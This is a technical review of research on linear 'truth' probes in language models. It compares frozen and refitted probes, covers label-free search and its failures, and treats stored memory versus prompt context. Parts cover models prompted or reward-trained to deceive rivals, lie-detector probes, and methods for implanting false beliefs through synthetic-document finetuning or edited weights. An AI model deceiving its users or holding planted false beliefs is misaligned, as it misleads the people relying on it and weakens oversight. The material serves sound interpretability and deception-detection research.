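Refitting a probe for each prompt can create differences between prompts that come from the probe alone. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. A frozen probe, fitted on one version and applied unchanged to the other 14, had truth AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which on its own could suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of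 truth. On the version with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation did not reveal that they would disagree on rival trials.

Freezing a probe isn't always the better choice. Jayabahu also built a version of the game in which the model has to work out the flag's value, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes fitted on the original game and applied unchanged to this version scored as low as 0.282 on a reward-trained Gemma, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results. A refitted probe shows whether the information is present, while a frozen one shows whether it is still encoded where the original probe found it.

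The original game is seriously limited as evidence about truth because the prompt states the flag's value, so a probe that recovers the value may be reading a copy of the prompt. In terms of the eight-row table, the game sets one part of the context against an instruction about how to use it, and the model's memory plays no role. The queue version partly addresses this problem. The stated value was readable by layer 4, but a probe for the inferred value stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, so that probe was not simply reading a copied word. However, that result comes from a model prompted to deceive. Three attempts at reward training failed to produce a model that could play the queue version properly.

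The probes compared at 0.006 and 1.000 also differ in more than their labels. The mixed probes were trained on about 700 trials and the ally-fitted probes on about 350, and only the mixed probes' training data included rival trials. The comparison shows that the flag's value was recoverable, but not how much of the improvement came from breaking the correlation between truth and action.

Recovering the value also doesn't show that the model uses it, as we saw in the attempt to make the reward-trained Gemma truthful. When the mixed probe's direction was added to the activations of a Gemma prompted to deceive, the share of truthful answers on rival trials where the flag was 1 ranged from 37% to 52%, depending on the dose. Adding the ally-fitted direction had a larger effect, with a range of 16% to 93%, even though the ally-fitted probe was worse at reading the truth.

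### Earlier versions of the objection

In work on grammar, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already warned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. To test this, they gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about the activations than the linear probe's.

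This control tests for memorisation by the probe. It doesn't solve the eight-row problem, because memory and context may both be present in the activations, and a probe that reads either one would do badly on random labels. Other controls can test for a particular alternative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position leaves only position to learn, and all 50 real probes in the main analysis beat the probes trained on shuffled labels.

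Levinstein and Herrmann applied the objection to truth. They listed properties that a probe could learn in place of truth without losing accuracy on the usual training sets, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X". An experimenter can rule out some of these by adding examples, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence. To try to rule out the first property, they added 550 negated statements about companies and the un-negated scientific facts to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

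Contrast-consistent search seemed to offer a way out, since it uses no labels. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features would share the logical consistency of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions shares it. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and let the probe give h to the "Yes" version of each question and 1 − h to the "No" version. The loss for each pair is then

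[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0

which is the lowest possible value. The property could be whether the question mentions a fish.

The theorem doesn't show that the search will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, but the problem did occur in experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the fitted probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt said what someone called Alice thought of the film, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes might only have detected whether the proposed answer repeated the word in Alice's opinion, but either way the probes were reading the context. Logistic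 regression with correct labels worked well in all the experiments, because Alice's opinion and the right answer disagreed in its training data.

Evidence from models trained to give different answers in different contexts is more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the arithmetic task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They fitted probes on the Alice prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, and applied them to the Bob prompts, where the two often differ. In the middle layers, the probes' outputs still mostly matched the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that follows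 Bob's answers and one that follows the truth, and 75% when they trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones.

In later layers the probes sometimes followed the output instead, as Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes did. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer where a probe performs close to its best on its training task. Their results also help explain what went wrong with CCS. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard prompts when fitted on Alice's easy prompts alone, but 15% when the training data included both characters. The added variation may have led CCS to find something more prominent than truth, as Alice's opinion did in the film reviews.

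Labelled probes can benefit from the same variation. von Klinski and colleagues note that in some datasets used to train lie detectors, the system prompt alone predicts whether an answer is honest. They built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it: how likely the model is to give the answer, what the character it is playing believes, or whether the answer follows instructions. In the third test, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidates are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]". All eight published probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions. This is good evidence that better training examples can remove the ambiguities an experimenter has thought of.

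### A test that crosses the three labels

A full test would fill all eight rows. The experimenter first selects questions on which the model's stored answer is stable, some of which will be right and some wrong. For each question, the experimenter then prepares two statements, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong one, and two documents, one supporting each statement. If the model gets a question wrong, the wrong statement uses the model's own answer.

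The next step is to freeze an ordinary probe fitted on rows 1 and 8, then measure its AUROC within each of the four pairings of stored answer and document. Every AUROC below is computed against the world label to avoid reporting the same result twice.

| Stored answer | Document | Rows | Probe tracks the world | Probe tracks memory | Probe tracks the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1, 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
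| right | wrong | 2, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 3, 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | 4, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Real results will probably fall between these patterns. If a probe adds memory and context signals of equal strength, the four values will be about 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Values below 0.5 in both middle lines would be harder to explain. If the score is a weighted sum of the three signals, with weights w, m and c, these results require w + m < c and w + c < m. Adding the inequalities gives 2w < 0, so being true would have to lower a statement's score. A more likely explanation is a difference in wording between the true and false statements, which the experimenter should check for before drawing any conclusion.

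An AUROC of 0.5 could also mean that the probe follows the document on half the questions and memory on the rest, or that the activations no longer contain either answer. Scores for individual questions can reveal such a split. To check whether the activations still contain either answer, the experimenter can refit the probe on all eight rows, once with each set of labels, and test it on questions not used in fitting. Suppose the frozen probe follows the document when the stored answer is right and the document is wrong, but a probe refitted with memory labels scores close to 1 on the same items. Then the stored answer is still in the activations, and the frozen probe was reading something else. Failure to find the stored answer would be weaker evidence that it was gone, as with the misled witnesses.

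The prescribed answer, meaning the one the prompt tells the model to give, is a fourth label to control. The experimenter can run the whole test twice, telling the model to answer from the document in one run and from its own knowledge in the other. If a probe's ranking of the same statements changes with the instruction, it is at least partly tracking the prescribed answer. A prompt that declares an "opposite day" also separates the prescribed answer from the true one. A probe's failure on sycophantic answers raises the same question of whether it was tracking the prescribed answer. The test also needs documents on unrelated subjects as a baseline.

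Lu (2026) ran a smaller test of this kind in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, crossing whether a model's answer is correct with whether the model later judges it correct. The second label is close to memory, although it measures the model's verdict on an answer it has already given. Lu fitted difference-of-means probes using only the correctness labels and applied them to a different subject. Where the two labels disagreed, the probes followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons.

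Examples are hardest to find for the rows with a wrong stored answer, because a capable model makes few confident mistakes about simple facts. The mistakes it does make are likely to involve popular misconceptions or obscure details, so these questions may differ from the rest in ways that a probe can detect.

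## Telling the state of the world from the model's memory

When a prompt contains only a statement, a probe's score can track only the world or the model's memory, because there is no other context. The activations the probe reads depend only on the statement and the model's trained weights. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney the day after training ended, the score for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could not change, because the statement, the weights and the probe would all stay the same. Facts about the world can affect the score only through the model's training text and the labels used to fit the probe.

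Labelled examples can teach a probe something that the model's memory lacks. Suppose a model has stored the country of 60% of the towns in a test set and nothing about the rest. A probe that reads this memory perfectly and guesses on the others will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. But town names often hint at a country, and the probe can learn to use these hints from the labels. If they give the right answer for 70% of the remaining towns, accuracy rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%, although the model's memory is unchanged.

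In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something similar with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They collected multiple-choice questions about events after March 2025, when the models were already out, and dropped any question that one of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly even once in 11 open-ended attempts. On the remaining questions about current events, a classifier built with Azaria and Mitchell's method still gave the right option its highest score 49% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The weights cannot contain a record of events that happened after training, so the classifier probably used background knowledge that made one option more plausible, or wording that tends to go with right answers. On another set of news questions, it scored the right option highest only 28% to 41% of the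 time.

### Statements about things that do not exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested what probes do when the model has nothing stored at all. They made up names for cities, countries, medicines, diseases and words, and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They define three possible verdicts on a statement φ, given a model's internal knowledge K:

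- true, if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false, if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither, if both probabilities fall short of their thresholds, ζ and ξ

Most earlier probes can only classify a statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that these probes wrongly treat truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line, which leaves no place for a statement the model has no information about. They also object to treating human labels as a record of what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may not represent the statement as either true or false. Finally, they object to reading only the final token, because the relevant information may not reach it.

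Their own probe, sAwMIL, reads every token. For each of three verdicts (true, false and neither), it first fits a classifier to whole statements, assuming that at least one token in a matching statement carries the signal. It then picks the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the statement that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fits a final linear classifier to those. A last step combines the three classifiers into a probability for each verdict. The probe also uses conformal prediction, which gives each statement a set of possible labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. A set with more than one label indicates uncertainty.

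Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared methods on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using more than 22,000 statements. They added conformal prediction to the ordinary true-or-false probes too, so that these could also abstain, but they still often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. A confident score from such a probe is therefore not evidence that the model has stored anything about the statement. The three-way probe did much better and carried over best to new topics.

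The three-way probe has one advantage in the comparison, because the ordinary probes had no invented names in their training data. A simple three-way classifier that read only the last token did about as well as sAwMIL on the topic it was trained on, so much of the improvement seems to come from adding a third kind of example. The probe might also label statements "neither" because they contain made-up words, not because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation, and suggest testing events from after a model's training.

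They also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and conclude that truth and falsehood do not share a single axis. The third group could produce this result by itself. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 3) for invented ones. Subtracting the average of the other two groups from each gives

true against the rest: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, −1.5)

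false against the rest: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 1.5) = (−1.5, −1.5)

These directions are at right angles, even though the true and false groups lie at opposite ends of a line. The finding is good evidence that invented statements occupy a distinct region of the activation space, but weaker evidence that true and false statements each do.

### When the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong

A probe that is more accurate than the model's own answers does not necessarily have access to anything beyond the model's memory. In 2023 experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-J answered 84.1% of science questions correctly, and a probe answered 88.6% correctly. The gap was wider on a set of crowdsourced claims, where GPT-J scored 50.4% and the probe 71.0%. But 50.4% is about what guessing would give on true-or-false claims, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed the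 result.

The probe had also learned from labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets. In four of six cases, a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone. The model's answers therefore used some information that the probe missed.

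*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful comparison. It measures knowledge of a fact much as an AUROC would, by the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from the probability that the model generates an answer, the probability that it calls the answer true when asked, or a linear probe. The table shows the scores from Gemma-2-9B for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

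| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

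The probe puts both right answers on top, though with a cut-off of 0.5 it would reject all six.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based measure (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one when the experimenters added it to the sampled answers.

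The same experiment shows how far the probe is from tracking the world. At least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was right for 44.3% of questions, so a probe that tracked the world would have picked a right answer for all of those questions. The actual probe picked a right answer for 23.7% of questions, and the model's default answer was right for 21.2%. The probe recovered some stored knowledge that the default answers missed, but it did not identify right answers that the model had apparently guessed without knowing.

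### Implanting a false fact

Experimenters can also put a falsehood into the model's memory. If a probe then scores it as true with no supporting text in the prompt, the probe is tracking the model's memory, not the world.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a way to make a model believe a false fact. They write a detailed account of a world in which the fact is true, such as one where bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then generates tens of thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and revises them for realism and consistency. They train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary training text.

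Wang and colleagues fitted a difference-of-means probe to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations. The probe was about 95% accurate on statements about cities and number comparisons. On the implanted facts, it scored many false statements as true and many of the corresponding true statements as false. The same thing happened with Llama 3.3 70B.

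Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts of varying plausibility. They counted an implant as successful only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. They also trained "adversarial probes" on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, into which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. They trained each probe on 59 of 60 facts, some implanted and some not, labeled by whether they were true in the world, and tested it on the remaining one.

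| Kind of false fact | Example | Ordinary truth probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group | mostly fooled | missed every one |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour | mostly fooled | missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | mostly fooled | detected |
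| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | fooled much less often | detected |

The ordinary probe's failures are strong evidence that it follows memory where memory and the world differ. Its better performance on blatant falsehoods doesn't show that it tracks the world there, because the model's original training included a great deal about gravity, and some of that knowledge probably survives the new training. Wang and colleagues found that Haiku, after being trained on the false inverse cube law, used it to solve a physics problem but picked out the real law when shown descriptions of both.

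Stored knowledge can also explain which falsehoods the adversarial probe caught. The BRICS story and the inverse cube law of gravity are both false, so a probe that tracked the world would catch both. But the model's original training text contradicts only the inverse cube law, and the probe caught only the kinds of falsehood that such text contradicts.

A probe might correctly detect an implanted false fact even if the model no longer represents that fact as false. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising synthetic material. But one adversarial probe they examined responded to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that.

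Slocum and colleagues also tried implanting facts with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one fact with another, and with a persuasive system prompt asserting the falsehood. AlphaEdit did poorly across their tests, often changing one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief. The system prompt led the ordinary probe to classify falsehoods as true about as widely as training on documents did. But the prompted models often stopped asserting the claim when another model argued against it, while models trained on documents mostly kept asserting it. The ordinary probe therefore did not distinguish claims that would hold up under challenge from claims the model would abandon.

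A different way of reading activations does separate the two. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into the words it makes more likely in the output. The paper measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up in versions of Qwen3-8B. These words were prominent when the original model had a false fact in its prompt. When a model had been trained on documents about a false fact, the words were not prominent as it dealt with that fact, but they were when its prompt contained a different false fact.

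For the original model, Sutradhar and Roger used answers written by another version of the model that went along with the falsehood, so the lens might have picked up a reaction to those answers. But they found similar results when the models read only the prompt. They also found that implanting facts one at a time made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones. High probe scores in such models could partly reflect this general loss of ability, although Slocum and colleagues checked that their ordinary probes still worked on simple true and false statements.

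### Familiarity, text probability and common opinion

A probe that reads something stored in the weights may be detecting how familiar a claim is rather than whether the model treats it as true. Training on thousands of documents about baking cakes at 450°F also makes the claim familiar, and familiarity might raise a probe's score as it raises people's ratings of truth. But familiarity alone would not explain why the probes scored the original claim about 350°F as false, since that claim presumably appeared many times in the model's earlier training. Negated statements provide another check. "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia" contains the same names as its false counterpart, so a probe can't tell the two apart by how familiar the names are. About half of the statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used are negated.

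Ye and colleagues tested the effect of frequency more directly by comparing common entities with ones that appear exactly once in OLMo 2's training text. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe's scores for right answers averaged 82% for common entities and 84% for rare ones. They take this as evidence that the model stores rare facts but fails to retrieve them. However, the average leaves out wrong answers, so a probe that gave every answer 84% would do just as well. The classifier that chose among four options is more informative. It was right 90.8% of the time for common entities and 75.7% for rare ones, while the model's own answers were right 86.5% and 53.6% of the time. Frequency clearly helps, but a single appearance may be enough for the classifier to do well. Some of that 75.7% probably doesn't come from memory, since the same kind of classifier beat chance on events the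 model could not have read about.

The probability of the text is a harder confound to rule out, because training on the synthetic documents makes "450°F" a more likely continuation as well as a stored fact. Work on hidden knowledge gives better evidence here. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly with the model's default answer as the right example and a less typical sampled answer as the wrong one, so the more probable answer was usually the true one. A probe that had learned only probability would have done well in training but ranked correct answers that the model never generated near the bottom, whereas the actual probe sometimes ranked them first. However, those answers came from a database and the wrong ones came from the model, so a difference in style might have helped the probe. Adding wrong answers from the same database would test this.

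Common opinion is the least tested of the three. The synthetic documents all agree with one another, so a model trained on them learns both that cakes bake best at 450°F and that everyone says so. TruthfulQA's questions do separate truth from popular belief, but a probe trained on them could do well by learning that popular answers are usually wrong.

A better test would implant a false claim using documents that present it as true but little known. A probe that tracks common opinion should score the claim low, while one that tracks the model's stored answer should score it high. One example suggests that a model can distinguish common opinion from its stored answer. After Slocum and colleagues implanted the baking claim in Qwen3-32B, the model wrote in one chain of reasoning that 350°F was the common advice, but still settled on 450°F.

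## How a supplied premise moves the probe's reading

An experimenter can put a premise before a statement without changing the facts or the model's weights. If the probe's score for the statement changes, the premise must have caused the change. A probe that read only the model's memory would give the same score with or without the premise.

When a premise changes the probe's score, the probe could be responding to what the premise asserts, to related words, or to any extra text. Schouten and colleagues designed tests to tell these explanations apart.

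### Affirmed, denied and scrambled premises

The tests use two collections of sentences, EntailmentBank and SNLI. EntailmentBank pairs school science questions with facts that support the right answer. For a question about whether a tree's trunk provides "air" or "support", one premise is that the trunk is the part that supports the tree. SNLI contains descriptions of pictures. If a picture shows four children playing in water, it follows that the children are wet. The model may have the science answers in memory, but it is not given the pictures, so it can only get their content from the prompt.

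The prompt labels each premise "correct" or "incorrect". It then does the same for the hypothesis, which is the answer or description that the probe has to judge. Schouten and colleagues run the prompt with each label on the hypothesis and combine the probe's two outputs:

score = ½ [1 + p(hypothesis labelled correct) − p(hypothesis labelled incorrect)]

If extra text raises both outputs by the same amount, the score doesn't change, so a uniform shift can't be mistaken for a change in the verdict.

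The premise effect is how far an affirmed premise moves the score:

premise effect = score with the affirmed premise − score with no premise

Schouten and colleagues use four error scores, numbered E1 to E4, to compare other movements with this one. Suppose a probe gives the answer "support" the following scores.

| Premise in the prompt | Score | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | |
| labelled correct | 0.80 | (premise effect = 0.30) |
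| random letters | 0.65 | E1 = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 |
| unrelated | 0.71 | E2 = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7 |
| labelled incorrect | 0.56 | E3 = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2 and E4 = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 |

E1 and E2 should be zero, because neither random letters nor an unrelated sentence is a reason to think differently about tree trunks.

E3 and E4 both use the denied premise, but they are based on opposite assumptions about how the model should treat it. E3 assumes that the model should accept the denial and treat the premise as false, so the premise's support for the answer should disappear or reverse. It penalises ignoring the denial by measuring how much of the premise effect remains. E4 assumes that the model should rely on what it already represents as true, so it should treat trunks as supporting trees whatever the label. It penalises following the denial by measuring how much difference the label makes.

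E3 and E4 cannot both be zero for a probe that responds to premises. In the example they add up to 1, the lowest possible total. If the denied premise had lowered the probe's score to 0.41, E3 would be 0 and E4 would be 1.3. If it had raised the score to 0.86, more than the affirmed premise did, E3 would be 1.2 and E4 would be 0.2, and neither assumption would justify the result.

### What moved the scores

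Schouten and colleagues fitted each kind of probe twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. The table shows average results for the difference-of-means probe on Llama-2-7B, at the layer where it was most accurate.

| Test data | Premises in training? | Supported hypotheses (premise affirmed / denied) | Contradicted hypotheses (premise affirmed / denied) | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
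|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | no | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science | yes | 0.86 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Pictures | no | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Pictures | yes | 0.92 / 0.77 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Premises changed the scores even of probes trained without them. The picture examples are better evidence for this than the science questions, because the model has no memory of the pictures. On the science questions, the true premises support answers that the model may already have stored, so part of the gap between 0.71 and 0.31 could come from memory. The wording of some SNLI hypotheses reveals their label, but that wording is the same with and without the premise, so it can't explain why the score changes when the premise is added.

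Training the probes with premises made them more sensitive to premises and produced a different truth direction. Both the direction and its sensitivity to context therefore depend partly on whether the training examples contained any context.

The results for denied premises are the opposite of what reliance on memory would produce. Llama-2-7B had knowledge about tree trunks that could have outweighed a denial, yet on the science questions the denial removed nearly all of the gap between right and wrong answers. For the pictures, the prompt was the only source of information, but the denial made little difference to the probes' scores. A prompt saying that the description of children playing in water was false would still, on average, have raised the score for "The children are wet". A low E4 on the pictures therefore can't be due to the model's prior knowledge of the premise, because it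 had none. The probe was more likely responding to the match in subject between the two sentences.

The probes' response to irrelevant text is harder to excuse. An E1 of 1 means that a string such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" moved the probe's score as far as a real premise did. Probes trained without premises often had an E1 close to 1. On Llama-2-13B, the most accurate logistic-regression probe trained without premises had an E1 of 1.80 on the science questions. Training with premises lowered it to 0.54.

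These ratios measure the size of a movement but not its direction, so scrambled text might push right and wrong answers up and down at random without much effect on accuracy. The ratios also grow when the premise effect is small, as it is for probes trained without premises. Some of the "unrelated" science premises are on the same subject as the question, such as the sentence about bark given with the tree-trunk question. Still, the probes should not respond to random letters, and Schouten and colleagues conclude that these probes do not justify attributing beliefs to a model.

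Schouten and colleagues found no layer of Llama-2-7B at which a probe was both accurate and unaffected by premises, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to read the model's memory alone. They take this to suggest that the model doesn't keep a fully separate record of how likely a statement was before it read the premise. But none of the training sets contained premises that contradicted the right answer, so the probes were not trained to find a direction that such premises don't affect.

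Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to increase the prompt's influence on the probe. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the tuned version tended more towards E4 errors than the original, so the probe's scores depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but the result makes sense because an assistant is trained to act on what its prompt contains.

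### Moving the premise inside the model

Those results don't show whether the model uses the direction or the probe merely finds a trace of the outcome there. Schouten and colleagues tested this by changing the premise's activations but not its words. They took affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B and shifted the activations at the word "correct" and the following full stop backwards along the truth direction, in layers 8 to 14. They then ran the model on the rest of the text and applied the probe to the hypothesis.

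Scores for supported hypotheses fell by at most about 10 percentage points, and scores for contradicted hypotheses rose. The experimenters had not intervened on the hypothesis, so the effect must have reached it through the model's own processing. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it combines a premise with the text that follows.

It is unlikely to be the only route. Relabelling the premises as incorrect lowered the difference-of-means probe's average score for supported answers from 0.86 to 0.58 on the same model, a drop almost three times as large as the push's largest effect. The logistic regression direction had less effect than the difference-of-means direction, as in Marks and Tegmark's earlier experiments.

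### Passages that agree with memory

Real prompts usually contain whole passages rather than single premises. Bao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with short factual statements and no context, then tested them on three tasks with a text in the prompt. Two were reading-comprehension sets, SciQ (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). The third, XSum, required the probes to separate accurate summaries of news articles from inaccurate ones. The probes beat chance on all three, and Bao and colleagues conclude that the probes generalise from facts the model has stored to facts supplied in the prompt.

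They also distinguish two standards. Following a false passage counts as success if the standard is what the passage supports, and as failure if the standard is what is true. But none of their tests uses a passage that contradicts the facts. A SciQ passage contains the right answer to a science question, and the model may have the same answer in memory. These items fall in the two rows of the eight-row table where all the standards agree.

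Suppose the model has stored the answers to 80% of the questions. A probe that tracked only those stored answers, and was at chance on the rest, would classify 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the answers correctly. So would a probe that tracked only the passages and had a 10% error rate. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would have to edit the passages to support wrong answers.

Summaries are a better test of context because a model is less likely to remember the contents of one news article. However, the accurate summaries came from the original dataset, while the inaccurate ones came from a separate collection of mostly machine-written text. A probe could therefore do well by distinguishing journalists' prose from a machine's.

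In another test, Bao and colleagues placed five solved examples before a multiple-choice question, and in one version three of the five had wrong answers. The probes did about as well as when all five were right, so they seem to track whether the final answer is correct rather than how truthful the prompt is overall. But the wrong examples were about other questions, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the answer being tested.

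A probe can be useful even if we don't know which source it reads. Bao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions and kept those that a probe scored above 0.5, which raised the share of right answers from 55% to 64%. Based on their figures, the filter kept about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

Slocum and colleagues ran the only direct test so far of a prompt that contradicts memory. They used false system prompts, and the probe's reading followed the prompt. Even so, the model may have kept track of the conflict. Sutradhar and Roger found words for falsehood in Qwen3-8B's activations, which suggests that it did. They also report that when this model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

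### How far context turns the truth vector

Instead of asking how a fixed probe's score changes, an experimenter can ask how context changes the difference between truth and falsehood itself. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Shivam Adarsh and colleagues gave each statement to a model in four prompts. Two told the model to answer that the statement holds and two told it to answer that it doesn't, in each case once with context and once without. They recorded the activations a just before the model began its answer. For each statement, the truth vector is

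v = a(told to give the true answer) − a(told to give the false answer)

They then compared the vectors with and without context by angle and by length:

θ = arccos[ (v_with · v_without) / (|v_with| |v_without|) ]

relative magnitude = |v_with|² / |v_without|²

If the vector is (2, 0) without context and (1.5, 1.5) with it, the angle is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 4.5 / 4 = 1.125. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

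Adarsh and colleagues found that the angle between the two vectors went through three phases in all four models they tested. It was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, then dropped sharply to a minimum near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. In the last phase it usually stayed flat, but in three of the models it rose again when the passage contradicted what the model was assumed to have stored. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that parts of the model that retrieve stored answers compete with parts that read the context.

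Context also tended to lengthen the vector in Llama, but hardly changed its length in Mistral. In Llama's final layer, the relative magnitude averaged 1.34 for passages that agreed with the model's memory and 1.20 for passages that contradicted it. Mistral's figures for the same passages were 1.02 and 0.98.

To check whether any passage would turn the vector as much, the experimenters also gave the models passages that belonged to other statements. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 degrees further than these mismatched ones, while agreeing passages turned it 10 degrees less. For SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, both differences were 2 degrees.

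The labels "agreeing" and "contradicting" may not fit the models tested. They come from ConflictQA, a dataset built around the memory of larger models, and Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may lack the knowledge in question. They also kept only the statements for which a model followed all four prompts. With a passage present, Llama followed the prompts on 41% of the agreeing statements and 51% of the contradicting ones, so the comparison leaves out about half or more of each set.

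### Truth or the instructed answer?

A more basic problem with the truth vector is that it compares two instructions. The model has just read which answer to give, and the activations before its reply may represent that answer whether or not it is true. Jayabahu's access-flag game shows that activations can represent both the truth and the prescribed answer at once. In the final layer of one Mistral model in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe for the flag's true value had an AUROC of 1.000, and a probe for the prescribed letter had an AUROC of 0.975.

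The angle and the relative magnitude would be exactly the same if every truth label in the dataset were wrong. Wrongly marking a true statement as false swaps its "true" and "false" answers, so v_with becomes −v_with and v_without becomes −v_without. The two minus signs cancel in the formula for the angle, and squaring removes them from the relative magnitude. Both measures describe how context changes the difference between being told to answer "yes" and being told to answer "no", and truth may be only a small part of that.

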